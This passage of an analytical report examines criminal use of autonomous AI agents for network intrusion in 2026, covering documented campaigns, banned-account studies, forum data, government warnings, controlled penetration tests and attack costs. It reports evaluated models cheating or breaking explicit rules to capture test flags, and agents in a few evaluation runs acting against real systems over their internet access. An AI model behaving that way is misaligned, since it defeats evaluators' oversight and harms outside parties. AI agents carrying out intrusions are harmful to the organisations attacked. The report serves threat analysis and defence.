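Success rates calculated from the table are therefore rough, but they suggest that an agent's starting point matters a lot. The Aur0ra operator usually gave Cursor an existing way into a network, and broke into at least seven of the ten organisations in the chats. AIA0001's agents had to find their own way in and succeeded at about one website in 12. That rate can still be enough for an operator who has a long list of targets and spends almost no time on each.

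### What the operators had in common

In most of the campaigns, the operator worked from a list of organisations and cared little which ones were on it. Scanning software or the agents themselves found organisations with something exposed, and the operator attacked as many as possible. The exceptions were GTG-1002, the alleged theft of Taiwanese ambulance data and, to a lesser extent, the theft from payment firms.

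Attackers gave the agents short goals, as in the AIA0001 and OALABS cases. Agents received even less direction in a campaign run with ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing framework that appeared in July 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals*, reports that the security company Check Point found more than 400,000 agent messages about 292 targets, or nearly 1,400 per target, and no instructions from the attacker after the original setup. The message count indicates how much the agents did without supervision, but not how much of it worked, and Check Point's researchers also saw agents fail.

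Many of the campaigns ran agents in parallel and kept a written record that other agents could use. GTG-1002's harness did this in 2025, and Cairn's shared board does it for anyone who downloads the software. BOSSAI's operator had to transfer the notes manually, so this feature is less common than the lists and the short goals.

The number of agents is a poor guide to how autonomous an operation is. In May 2026 the security company Sophos found an attacker running about a dozen agents inside a customer's network. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes how the agents wrote nearly 80 malware modules and tested them against security products, with a person reviewing the results. The attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware, but the agents' recorded job was software development. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets*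 (2026) describes a larger team. Talos' *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (2026) describes a Turkish-speaking operator who wanted to divide troubleshooting, research, development and writing among four AI workers, but Talos found no sign that the system ever ran.

The operator's remaining work is largely judging results. This can become the bottleneck, as it did for BOSSAI's operator. A model can also do some of the judging, as when the OALABS attacker had Claude rank victims by likely ransom value.

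### Where they differed

Some operators used a single agent, while Gambit's used three harnesses and gave each a separate job. Dividing the work lets an operator use a cheap model for scanning and a better one for decisions, but someone has to move the results from one harness to the next.

How criminals make money seems to affect how much they delegate to AI agents. The card thieves left more to their agents than most of the extortionists did. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that SOCRadar found seven exposed servers linked to affiliates of two established ransomware gangs, INC and The Gentlemen. Affiliates carry out attacks with a gang's software in return for a share of the ransom. *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that they targeted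 an estimated 62 organisations and that people approved the AI's work, which fits the same pattern.

The difference may arise because card numbers come in a standard format and a thief can sell them without dealing with the victim. An extortionist has to negotiate and be able to return the data, so a careless agent can ruin the extortion, as JadePuffer's did in its first attack. Timing may also contribute to the difference, since most of the extortion cases came earlier, when models were weaker, although the gang affiliates' servers came to light as late as October.

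The operators in the first five rows of the table all used commercial models. Five of the six later campaigns used open-weight models, two of them alongside Claude. Only BOSSAI's operator is known to have run the attacking models privately.

### What 832 banned accounts show

The table can't show how common such campaigns are, because investigators found most of them through their operators' mistakes. The largest systematic count comes from Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned Claude accounts, which Anthropic's automated checks and investigators had found. The researchers summarised what each user had done and matched it to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques.

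They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together scores for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. Conventional risk formulas multiply these parts, which would give a score of zero to a user who had built working malware but had no known victim.

The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%, but not because users asked for a wider range of help, since the median was 16 techniques in both halves of the year. The mix of techniques shifted somewhat towards work inside networks. For example, attempts to list a victim's user accounts became 8.9% more frequent, while the development of tools and other capabilities fell by 12%.

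These shifts look small compared with a jump of 23 percentage points. Besides better detection, the explanation may be that many users scored close to the boundary of medium risk, so a modest rise in scores moved many of them across it. Guru and colleagues also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but a change in the share of risky accounts cannot establish that.

Only 54 people or groups, 6.5% of the users studied, had the model help them move through a victim's network. This is probably the study's closest measure of AI use in live intrusions, but it doesn't measure autonomy, because a user could have ordered every step. Lack of access to an agent doesn't explain the low figure, because about 80% of the users studied had misused Claude Code. Most therefore had a capable agent and used it mainly for preparation.

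The number of techniques a user tried predicted risk poorly. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, so it accounted for only about 7% of the variation. Disguising malicious files and writing malware were common among both low-risk and high-risk users, and several low-risk users had tried more than 30 techniques. The stage of the attack predicted risk better. Users who moved through networks had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all users.

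That last result may be partly circular. The score rises with the model's contribution and the seriousness of the impact, and a user who gets Claude to work inside a victim's network will tend to score high on both. The researchers checked for a similar problem with technical skill by removing it from the score, and the ranking barely changed. That check doesn't show whether the stage of attack predicts harm itself or only Anthropic's rating of it.

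The study relied on one developer's selection and scoring, and it ended before any of the unattended attacks in the table. The 6.5% is therefore best read as a figure for Claude's known abusers up to early 2026, and it could be too low for criminals today.

Talos, whose logs covered several developers' products, sorted what it found into malicious programming, scaling up criminal operations, and searching for software flaws. Few of its examples were autonomous intrusions. One involved a toolkit called Hephaestus, which could go from reconnaissance to lasting access with no human action. Its operators broke into a series of targets, mostly in Southeast Asia.

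### Google's six-hour case

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in September 2026, covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and of other companies' tools. In its best-known case, from the second quarter of the year, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to collect thousands of login credentials belonging to others. Investigators at Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, suspected a financial motive, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026).

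The attacker planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours, using an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. The agents scanned for weaknesses and dealt with technical problems without an operator. The short building time is at least as striking as the speed of the theft, because less than a year earlier the harness had been the most laborious part of GTG-1002's operation. But according to ITPro, the attacker had prepared some of the agents' instructions in advance. The six hours don't include that work or, apparently, the first break-in.

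Google found a separate system, also using agents, that managed more than 23,800 stolen secrets, such as passwords and access keys. Morris adds in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that Google had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a live target through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. That statement covers only attacks through zero-days. JadePuffer's agent broke in through an old, well-known flaw, and the AIA0001 operator needed only poorly secured sites.

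Google's researchers told the press that one can assume all attackers now use AI in some capacity. That includes criminals who have a chatbot translate a phishing message, so figures for AI use in general are very weak evidence of how often agents break in by themselves.

### What criminals discuss

Forum data has the same problem. The security company Bitsight followed thousands of posts on 16 underground forums between February and August 2026. In *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that discussion of AI grew by 45%, and that mentions of agents and two related subjects grew by 67%. If the AI discussion figure includes those mentions, their share of it grew by only about 15%.

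The 67% is hard to interpret because of the two related subjects, indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model will read) and the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to connect models to tools). People who discuss either may want to attack companies' AI systems rather than run agents of their own.

Bitsight's comparison with ordinary crime suggests that forum counts are not a reliable measure of crime. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% on the same forums, but Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026) shows that ransomware incidents reported to the firm rose by almost 40% between the second and third quarters. Takedowns and moves to private channels probably account for part of the fall in discussion, as Pogorelec notes. Growth in talk about AI could similarly overstate the growth in its criminal use.

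Other counts vary widely. TechRadar's *'In 2026, cybercrime has reached a point of total convergence'* (2026) cites a 1,500% increase in illicit discussions of AI, measured by the security company Flashpoint, while Recorded Future saw mentions of criminal AI guides fall sharply. Bitsight had earlier counted 5.1 million mentions of Gemini and 656,000 of Claude, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But Claude appears in six of the eleven campaigns in the table, and investigators have not named Gemini in any of them.

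The tools offered for sale are somewhat better evidence. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found in June that attackers were using AI to speed up routine tasks and were not taking up fully autonomous hacking as expected. By the end of Bitsight's study, a seller on a restricted forum was offering an autonomous penetration-testing platform. The seller claimed 1,072 findings, or possible weaknesses, across 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this. One advertisement shows that somebody expects customers, but not that there are many.

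The forum study by Hughes and colleagues is still the most careful evidence that ordinary criminals gained little from AI, at least up to its publication in March. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that criminals used AI successfully mainly to disguise patterns that defenders look for and to run social media bots for harassment and fraud, neither of which involves breaking into an organisation.

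### Police, insurance and victims' reports

US authorities began to treat attacks by agents as a general problem in November 2026, when the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX (reprinted in the Salina Post's *FBI warning*, 2026). According to the alert, criminals were using the framework by August, and attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours.

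A second notice on 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks and reported campaigns against several critical sectors since at least October. (The FBI wrote "super intelligence" to mean AI because of an executive order.) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) adds that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

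These warnings are good evidence that the problem has spread beyond a few well-known incidents, since both agencies deal with victims directly. The warnings don't give a rate, however. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) notes that the December notice contains no count of incidents, and that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

In the third quarter of 2026, Beazley Security, which is linked to the insurer Beazley, investigated one intrusion that AI agents had handled almost entirely. The agents tried several weaknesses until one worked, then spread through the network and took sensitive data. Among that quarter's ransomware cases where the firm could tell how the attacker got in, 47% began with stolen credentials, 28% with an exploited service and 19% with malware, mostly delivered by tricking someone into running a command. These methods were already familiar, though AI agents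 could have carried out some of the attacks.

Surveys of victims give a far higher figure. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) describes a poll of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis, in which 84% of ransomware victims reported that the attackers had used AI. This figure probably reflects what victims suspect rather than what they know, because Sophos warns that AI assistance often leaves no trace in a victim's records. Sophos could prove the use of AI in its own case only because the attacker had left the development system on a device it could examine. For the same reason, investigators' own counts are too low.

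### A small but growing share

The campaigns in the table reached about 200 organisations in well over a year, excluding the FortiGate devices and the Zhuhai operator's manual attacks. By comparison, ransomware gangs named 2,798 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Beazley Security. The comparison is rough because neither number is complete and the gangs may also have used agents against some of their victims. But undiscovered campaigns would have to be many times larger than the known ones for autonomous intrusion to be the typical form of cybercrime.

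The known cases are also becoming more frequent and more autonomous. In the summer, Sophos wrote that fully autonomous campaigns were unconfirmed at scale, and treated GTG-1002 as an anomaly. In July, Check Point Research wrote in its *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) that AI had "crossed from assistant to operator", but Defense One (2026) reported that a company executive said this was not yet fully autonomous hacking. Four months later, Check Point described the ARTEX campaign, which had 292 targets and ran without further instructions.

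The supply of tools has grown faster than the number of documented attacks. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that fewer than ten new ARTEX control panels became visible on the internet per week in August, and between 900 and 1,300 per week after the developer withdrew the code in October. The count includes panels run by many researchers and legitimate testers, and it counts a panel again if it moves to a new address. Half the panels were reachable for no more than about eight days, which could mean that people were trying out a tool they had read about or that criminals were changing servers.

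## What controlled tests show about ability and price

Investigators can rarely tell from attackers' servers how often agents fail or what each attempt costs. Researchers who run their own tests can measure both, because they choose the target, set the spending limit and count every attempt. By the end of 2025 an agent could do about as well as a good professional on a real network, and a year later the best models could break through a hardened simulated network. The reported prices are low, but some of the best-known ones are easy to misread.

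### Professionals and agents on one network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. One of the agents, ARTEMIS, was a harness the researchers built. Its supervising model assigns tasks to as many other agents as it needs, and a separate step checks each finding before submitting it. The professionals had student-level accounts on the network, so they did not have to gain initial access.

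The researchers scored each weakness by its severity and the skill needed to find and exploit it. A critical weakness earned eight points for severity and an informational one earned one. Anyone who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it got no credit for the difficulty of exploitation and lost a few points. The ranking covered up to ten hours of work.

| Participant | Rank out of 15 | Score | Findings | Share valid |
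|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 111.4 | 13 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2 | 95.2 | 11 | 82% |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 90.0 | 8 | 100% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | 11 | 55% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent (a research harness) with Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 23.6 | 7 | 57% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 5 | 80% |

ARTEMIS would still have come second if the scoring had counted only seriousness and not difficulty, though behind a different professional. Three other agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled early.

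The agents raised many more false alarms than the people did. Two of the 11 findings from the better version of ARTEMIS were wrong, as were five of the 11 from the other version. Eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked when the site had only sent it back to the login page.

The version of ARTEMIS that came seventh in the study cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost exactly the average American tester's salary. That salary is a low estimate of what a person costs, since the researchers paid their participants $2,000 each for about ten hours. The agents' costs exclude the pay of the researcher who watched them throughout, ready to stop them.

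The cheaper version may still have been better value. If spending was even over the run, it cost about $30 per valid finding in the ten scored hours, compared with about $66 for the better-performing version. Someone who needs to find the most serious weaknesses in one particular network would probably pay the extra, but someone with a long list of possible targets might not.

The harness made a large difference on the live network. GPT-5 outscored five of the professionals with ARTEMIS, two with Codex and none with CyAgent. On Cybench, a set of short hacking exercises, the same model did almost equally well with ARTEMIS (48.6%) and CyAgent (45.9%). Short exercises can therefore miss much of what a good harness adds to a long job.

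ARTEMIS also missed different weaknesses from the professionals. Exploiting one serious weakness required a graphical interface, so ARTEMIS missed it, although eight of the ten professionals found it. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old server that none of the professionals could get into, because their browsers would not load its web page. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that it had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them, though the hints covered only four weaknesses.

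The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so a real intruder would have had a harder time. On the other hand, the short time limit made the test harder, since most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The sample was also too small for proper statistical tests, and the models are now several generations old.

### Simulated company networks

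The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked how newer models perform on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The best-known is "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range does not test the initial break-in, the stage at which most of AIA0001's attempts on websites failed.

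Progress on such ranges has been fast. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a March 2026 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that the best public models had gone in 18 months from almost no progress on a simulated company attack to completing more than half of it. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model completed 22 steps on average and the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

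A later version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times. By July the strongest American models were averaging 28.5 of its 32 steps, so the range was becoming too easy to show differences between them.

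AISI then built harder ranges with the NCSC's advice. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so public users should not get the same results.

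Zero Energy addresses one of the main objections to the earlier tests, that the models only had to find a path somebody had prepared for them. It is weaker evidence about networks with an alert security team, because stronger controls are no substitute for people who notice an intruder and respond. In response to the result, the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

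### The effect of larger budgets

AISI also uses shorter tasks to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Aur0ra operator used through Cursor, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

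How far they exceeded them is uncertain, because the tests had too few hard tasks. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, so those results give only a minimum for its ability.

These estimates come from runs with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time under that limit, and when AISI removed it, the model solved the sixth every time too. The Last Ones allows 100 million tokens per run, and AISI expects models, especially the newest ones, to do better still with more. Tests with a small token budget can therefore underestimate what a model could do if its user spent more money.

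More spending does not help every model equally. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares models on Cybench by the cost of the tokens each used. Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved noticeably more exercises as the spending limit rose, but GPT-5.5 solved most of the exercises it could at the lower limit. On a separate set of defensive investigations, the strongest models came close to their best results after about 20 tool calls. The two sets of exercises tested different tasks, so these results don't establish that defence is cheaper than attack.

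The researchers applied the spending limits after the tests, by checking what each solved exercise had cost. An agent that knew its budget in advance might have worked differently.

### What the published prices include

The lowest headline prices come from challenges with clear targets. Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, reports a joint study by the AI security laboratory Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz. Their agents solved nine out of ten challenges modelled on real attacks and completed sophisticated ones for under $50 in model costs. Companies would typically have paid human researchers close to $100,000 to find such security flaws.

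That is a ratio of about 2,000 to one, but it compares two different jobs. The agents did not have to work out where to look, whereas a human researcher's price has to cover the days spent searching systems that turn out to be secure.

In more realistic conditions, the agents' costs doubled and their performance fell. Goldman does not report how far it fell, so we can't work out what each success cost. If the success rate had also halved, for example, each success would have cost four times as much as in the controlled setting. That would still be far below the human price, so the basic finding probably holds. Irregular works with several AI developers and Wiz sells security products, but neither commercial interest obviously explains a result this large.

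BountyBench, which some of the ARTEMIS researchers helped to build in 2025, was an earlier attempt to measure hacking in dollars. It is named after bug bounties, the rewards companies pay to people who report flaws. Its dollar figures therefore reflect what a finding is worth to the company, while Irregular's measure something different. In December 2025, Lin and colleagues wrote that leading models still scored around 50% or below on BountyBench's detection task.

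AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the price of one full attempt at a range, using 100 million tokens. An attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 completed only about 11 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones on average, so its attempts usually left the attack unfinished.

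DeepSeek's figure depends heavily on a discount. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, and developers charge much less for text they have recently processed. In May, DeepSeek's discounted rate was 1.45 cents per million tokens, about a hundredth of its normal rate for input, according to a price list published by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At that rate, 100 million tokens would cost $1.45 even if all of them qualified for the discount. AISI's $1.19 therefore implies that the price had fallen by July and that nearly all the text was repeated.

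Much of the apparent saving from open-weight models comes from comparing them with expensive models. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro at 28 cents. But CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar overall ability, on seven benchmarks from several fields. DeepSeek ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

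AISI calculated its costs from the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) adds that such figures do not measure what a real attack would cost, because they leave out failed attempts, servers and the operator's time.

### How far open-weight models lag

Testers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They find an earlier closed model that performs about as well as the open-weight one and compare the release dates. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months for the two it tested in 2026.

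CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached a similar result for that model. The two institutes also tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and CAISI (2026) published the results in July. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a later figure based on an index of cyber ability.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Lag in months | Score against leading closed models |
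|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8, across five fields | 32% against 71% on hacking exercises |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 on short tasks, more than 7 on The Last Ones | Not given |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 on short tasks, almost 7 on ranges | Not given |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 | 21% against 57% on building attack code |
| CAISI and AISI | Kimi K3 | Not given | 32% against 76% on building attack code, 17 steps against 28.5 on The Last Ones |
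| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Not given |

*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the 76% is an average for leading American models, which the institutes did not name. Small differences in these scores mean little, because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one of CAISI's reports and 24% in the other on the same benchmark.

A lag of four months can mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Mythos Preview came out between the two, and AISI considered it one of the largest jumps it had ever seen. If the leading models improve fast enough, the lag in months can shrink while the difference in tasks solved grows.

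The widest gap is in the most serious results. The most dangerous outcome of building attack code for a known flaw in a web browser's engine is the ability to run any program on the victim's machine. The leading closed models achieved this on 20 of 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

Kimi K3 did much better on the simulated network, where it completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had first completed it only about three months earlier, though more reliably. Measured by date of first success, open-weight models were closer behind than most of the table suggests. No equivalent comparison is possible yet on Zero Energy, because AISI has reported results only for OpenAI's models.

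It is hard to say whether the gap has changed since July. Barry's figure is higher than AISI's lowest estimate, but it uses a different index and a newer model. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, and all of these estimates put it well under a year.

### Why the tests can mislead

The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and the agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the NCSC considered attacks by the models available in March noisy and fairly easy to detect. A company that monitored its alerts might therefore have stopped many of the attacks that scored well. The range is more like a small business where nobody checks the alerts. CAISI limits its conclusion about Kimi K3 to small, weakly defended networks, which it judges the model capable of attacking on its own once somebody has given it access.

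Cheating may also inflate scores. In many of AISI's tests, a model proves its success by finding hidden text. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI examined took shortcuts or broke explicit rules to get it. Some shortcuts work only because a test is artificial, so success through them is weak evidence that a model could break into a real company's systems. But a criminal could use any shortcut that also exists in the real world.

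Other features of the tests make agents look weaker than they are. AISI used a simple harness as well as a small budget for its short tasks, and made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models. Lin and colleagues scored only ten hours of work, whereas AIA0001's successful break-ins typically took about 23 hours.

AISI's tests may also have become more restrictive. In August it disclosed that agents in a small number of runs had used their internet access to act against real systems. It paused its riskiest tests and tightened the controls on internet access before resuming most of them (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). AISI originally gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, so an agent without it may do worse than the same model used by a criminal.

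The biggest difference is probably that a criminal whose agent gets stuck can move on to another company, while an agent on a range has to get through one particular network. The thief in Gambit's case used DeepSeek and GLM models for the break-ins, and the versions of both that AISI tested got stuck well before the end of The Last Ones.

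## What an attack costs now, and what that changes

Criminals pay for failed attacks as well as successful ones, so two measures matter. Cost per target is the money spent on AI use divided by the number of organisations attacked, and cost per breach is the same money divided by the number broken into. The best-known figures from autumn 2026 run from about $3 to $50, and the two measures have often been confused in headlines. The AI bill was small by either measure, but it was only part of what the attacks cost.

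### Three sets of figures

NorForge's estimate concerns AIA0001, the cluster whose agents attacked about 1,200 websites. According to Forlini, the researchers told Reuters that the attacks had used about $5,000 worth of tokens and produced about 100 breaches, which is about $4 per target and $50 per breach. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that NorForge put the average project at about $5, including those that failed or stopped early, and the success rate at about 10%, which also gives about $50 per breach. The figures don't quite agree, since 1,200 projects at $5 would cost $6,000, or $60 for each of 100 breaches.

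This discrepancy matters less than where the $5 figure came from. NorForge could see the projects on the open panels but not how many tokens the agents had used, and it acknowledged considerable uncertainty. Some coverage left out this uncertainty. *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (Cross, 2026), for example, presents the $5,000 as money the attacker spent.

Gambit had records showing that the operator spent $7,005.71 through an account with a model router in the four weeks to 25 August. The operator continued for three more weeks, making about twice as many model calls per day. If the price per call stayed the same, the total would be about $17,500, close to the top of Sela's estimate of $12,000 to $18,000. The total would be at the bottom of that range if each later call cost about half as much, which is possible because the operator used several models.

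The $25 in the title of Sela's report comes instead from the operator's review of what 101 completed scans had cost. The mean was $25.46, and the range was $3.13 to $79.31.

SOCRadar's figure also comes from a bill. Faisal reports that 24 of the 28 Strix runs against payment and affiliate providers cost $75.77 in total, or $3.16 each. The 28 runs used 7.44 billion tokens, an average of 266 million each. If the 24 billed runs were typical, the operator paid about 1.2 cents per million tokens, almost exactly what AISI paid for DeepSeek's model in its July tests. The cost of about $3 per run therefore depends on a developer's very low price for repeated text, and that price could change.

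| Investigator | AI spending counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorForge | About $5,000, estimated | About 1,200 websites attacked | About $4 per target |
| NorForge | About $5,000, estimated | About 100 breaches | About $50 per breach |
| Gambit | Operator's own cost review | 101 completed scans | $25.46 per scan |
| Gambit | $12,000–18,000, partly estimated | Hundreds of companies attacked | A few dollars to a few tens of dollars per target |
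| SOCRadar | $75.77, billed | 24 scans | $3.16 per scan |

### Scans, break-ins and missing projects

Gambit's $25 and SOCRadar's $3 are prices for scans, which look for weaknesses but don't use them to break in. NorForge's $5 covers an entire project, from the first look at a website to success or failure.

Gambit contributed to the confusion. In its short description of the report, it describes agents compromising retailers "for about $25 each", but in the text Sela gives this as roughly the cost of each company targeted. Constantin more accurately called it the price of a scan. At the average price, the operator's 146 Strix runs would have cost about $3,700 in total, less than a third of the low estimate for the campaign. Most of the money must have gone on other work, presumably the break-ins and the operator's sessions with Hermes.

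SOCRadar's $3 figure tells us even less about the price of a theft. SOCRadar believes that Cairn took the card data, and no bill for Cairn's work has been found. Dividing $75.77 by the five organisations that lost records gives about $15 each, but that excludes the cost of the theft itself.

Strix scans have no standard price. A run cost eight times as much in Gambit's case as in SOCRadar's. The two operators used different models and may have asked for different depths of search.

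The cost per breach depends even more on what counts as a breach. Sela counted 27 companies compromised "to varying degrees" between 10 and 15 September. If the operator spent evenly over the last three weeks, those six days cost roughly $1,400 to $3,100, or $50 to $120 per compromised company. This estimate is rough because some of the scanning that led to these break-ins took place in August. Only two companies in the whole campaign are known to have lost the 600,000 card records. Dividing the campaign's total bill by those two gives $6,000 to $9,000 per breach.

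NorForge's count has a similar weakness. The groups on the open panels used different criteria for a completed project, so the 10% success rate mixes different kinds of access. One project might be complete once a backdoor was installed on a shop's server, while another might require an administrator's account.

The 57 attack projects that Gambit's operator deleted add to the uncertainty, since any successes among them would lower the cost per breach.

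### Costs that are not on the AI bill

These figures cover only AI use. Servers are the most obvious omission. The operator in SOCRadar's case used at least two, and sent traffic through a pool of more than 3,500 intermediary machines, according to ThreatRoundup. Somebody has to keep such equipment working. Ben Collier and colleagues argued in *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020) that much of the labour in online crime is tedious maintenance of this kind, and a takedown creates more of it.

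Preparation also adds to the cost of an attack. The operator SOCRadar described screened 188 merchants before the first run, and the one Gambit described had a library of 121 written procedures. This work costs about the same whether the operator then attacks ten companies or a thousand, so it adds little per target in a large campaign but could be most of the cost of a small one.

The operator's time is easier to price. Gambit's operator plausibly spent about 100 hours giving instructions and reading results. At $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues used for a professional tester, that time would be worth about $6,000 and would add between a third and a half to the campaign's AI bill. Many criminals would presumably work for less, but their time still has value if they could be doing something else with it.

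A thief also has to turn stolen data into money, which can mean finding a buyer, accepting a discount and paying someone to launder the proceeds. Finally, the thief risks arrest. Economists since Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) have treated punishment as a deterrent that offenders weigh by its likelihood. The Taiwanese prosecutions connected with BOSSAI show that the likelihood is not zero, but nobody can estimate it for the card thieves, whom investigators have not publicly identified. It probably rises with the number of victims, because each has a reason to investigate.

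### The OpenCode attack and stolen AI accounts

These omissions mean the published prices understate what an attack costs the criminal. But stolen AI accounts lower that cost, because somebody else pays for the tokens.

OpenCode makes an open-source coding agent and runs Console, an online service through which teams share access to AI models. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, explains that Console stores each team's API keys, the passwords that let software use a model at a customer's expense. On the night of 16 October 2026, attackers got into an older system that OpenCode was retiring. The breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked accounts with outside AI providers. OpenCode has not disclosed how many people that is. Its chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but that figure was for OpenCode, not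 Console.

Unexpected charges soon appeared on users' accounts. InternetUA's *Чергова діра в безпеці* (2026) reports bills of hundreds of dollars, with some users reporting more than $1,000, and Forlini cites losses of up to $1,700. At NorForge's estimate of $5 per project, $1,700 would pay for 340 attempts to break into a website.

Some of the cost moved from the account holders to the companies that served them. OpenAI said it was working with OpenCode to refund its customers, and OpenCode said refunds for unauthorised charges were already under way. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they believed the breach had exposed. OpenCode had further costs because the attackers kept trying to get into its systems for 48 hours and its team ran defensive AI agents around the clock.

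It is unclear what the thieves did with the access. OpenCode connected the breach with a "large-scale distillation attack", in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenCode Breach Hits 1.4% of Console Users* (2026) notes that sceptics thought this a stretch and that it remains unproven. Nor has anyone shown that the stolen keys were used for other break-ins. The OALABS case is better evidence that criminals use stolen AI access this way, since its attacker broke into companies with copies of Claude taken from other people.

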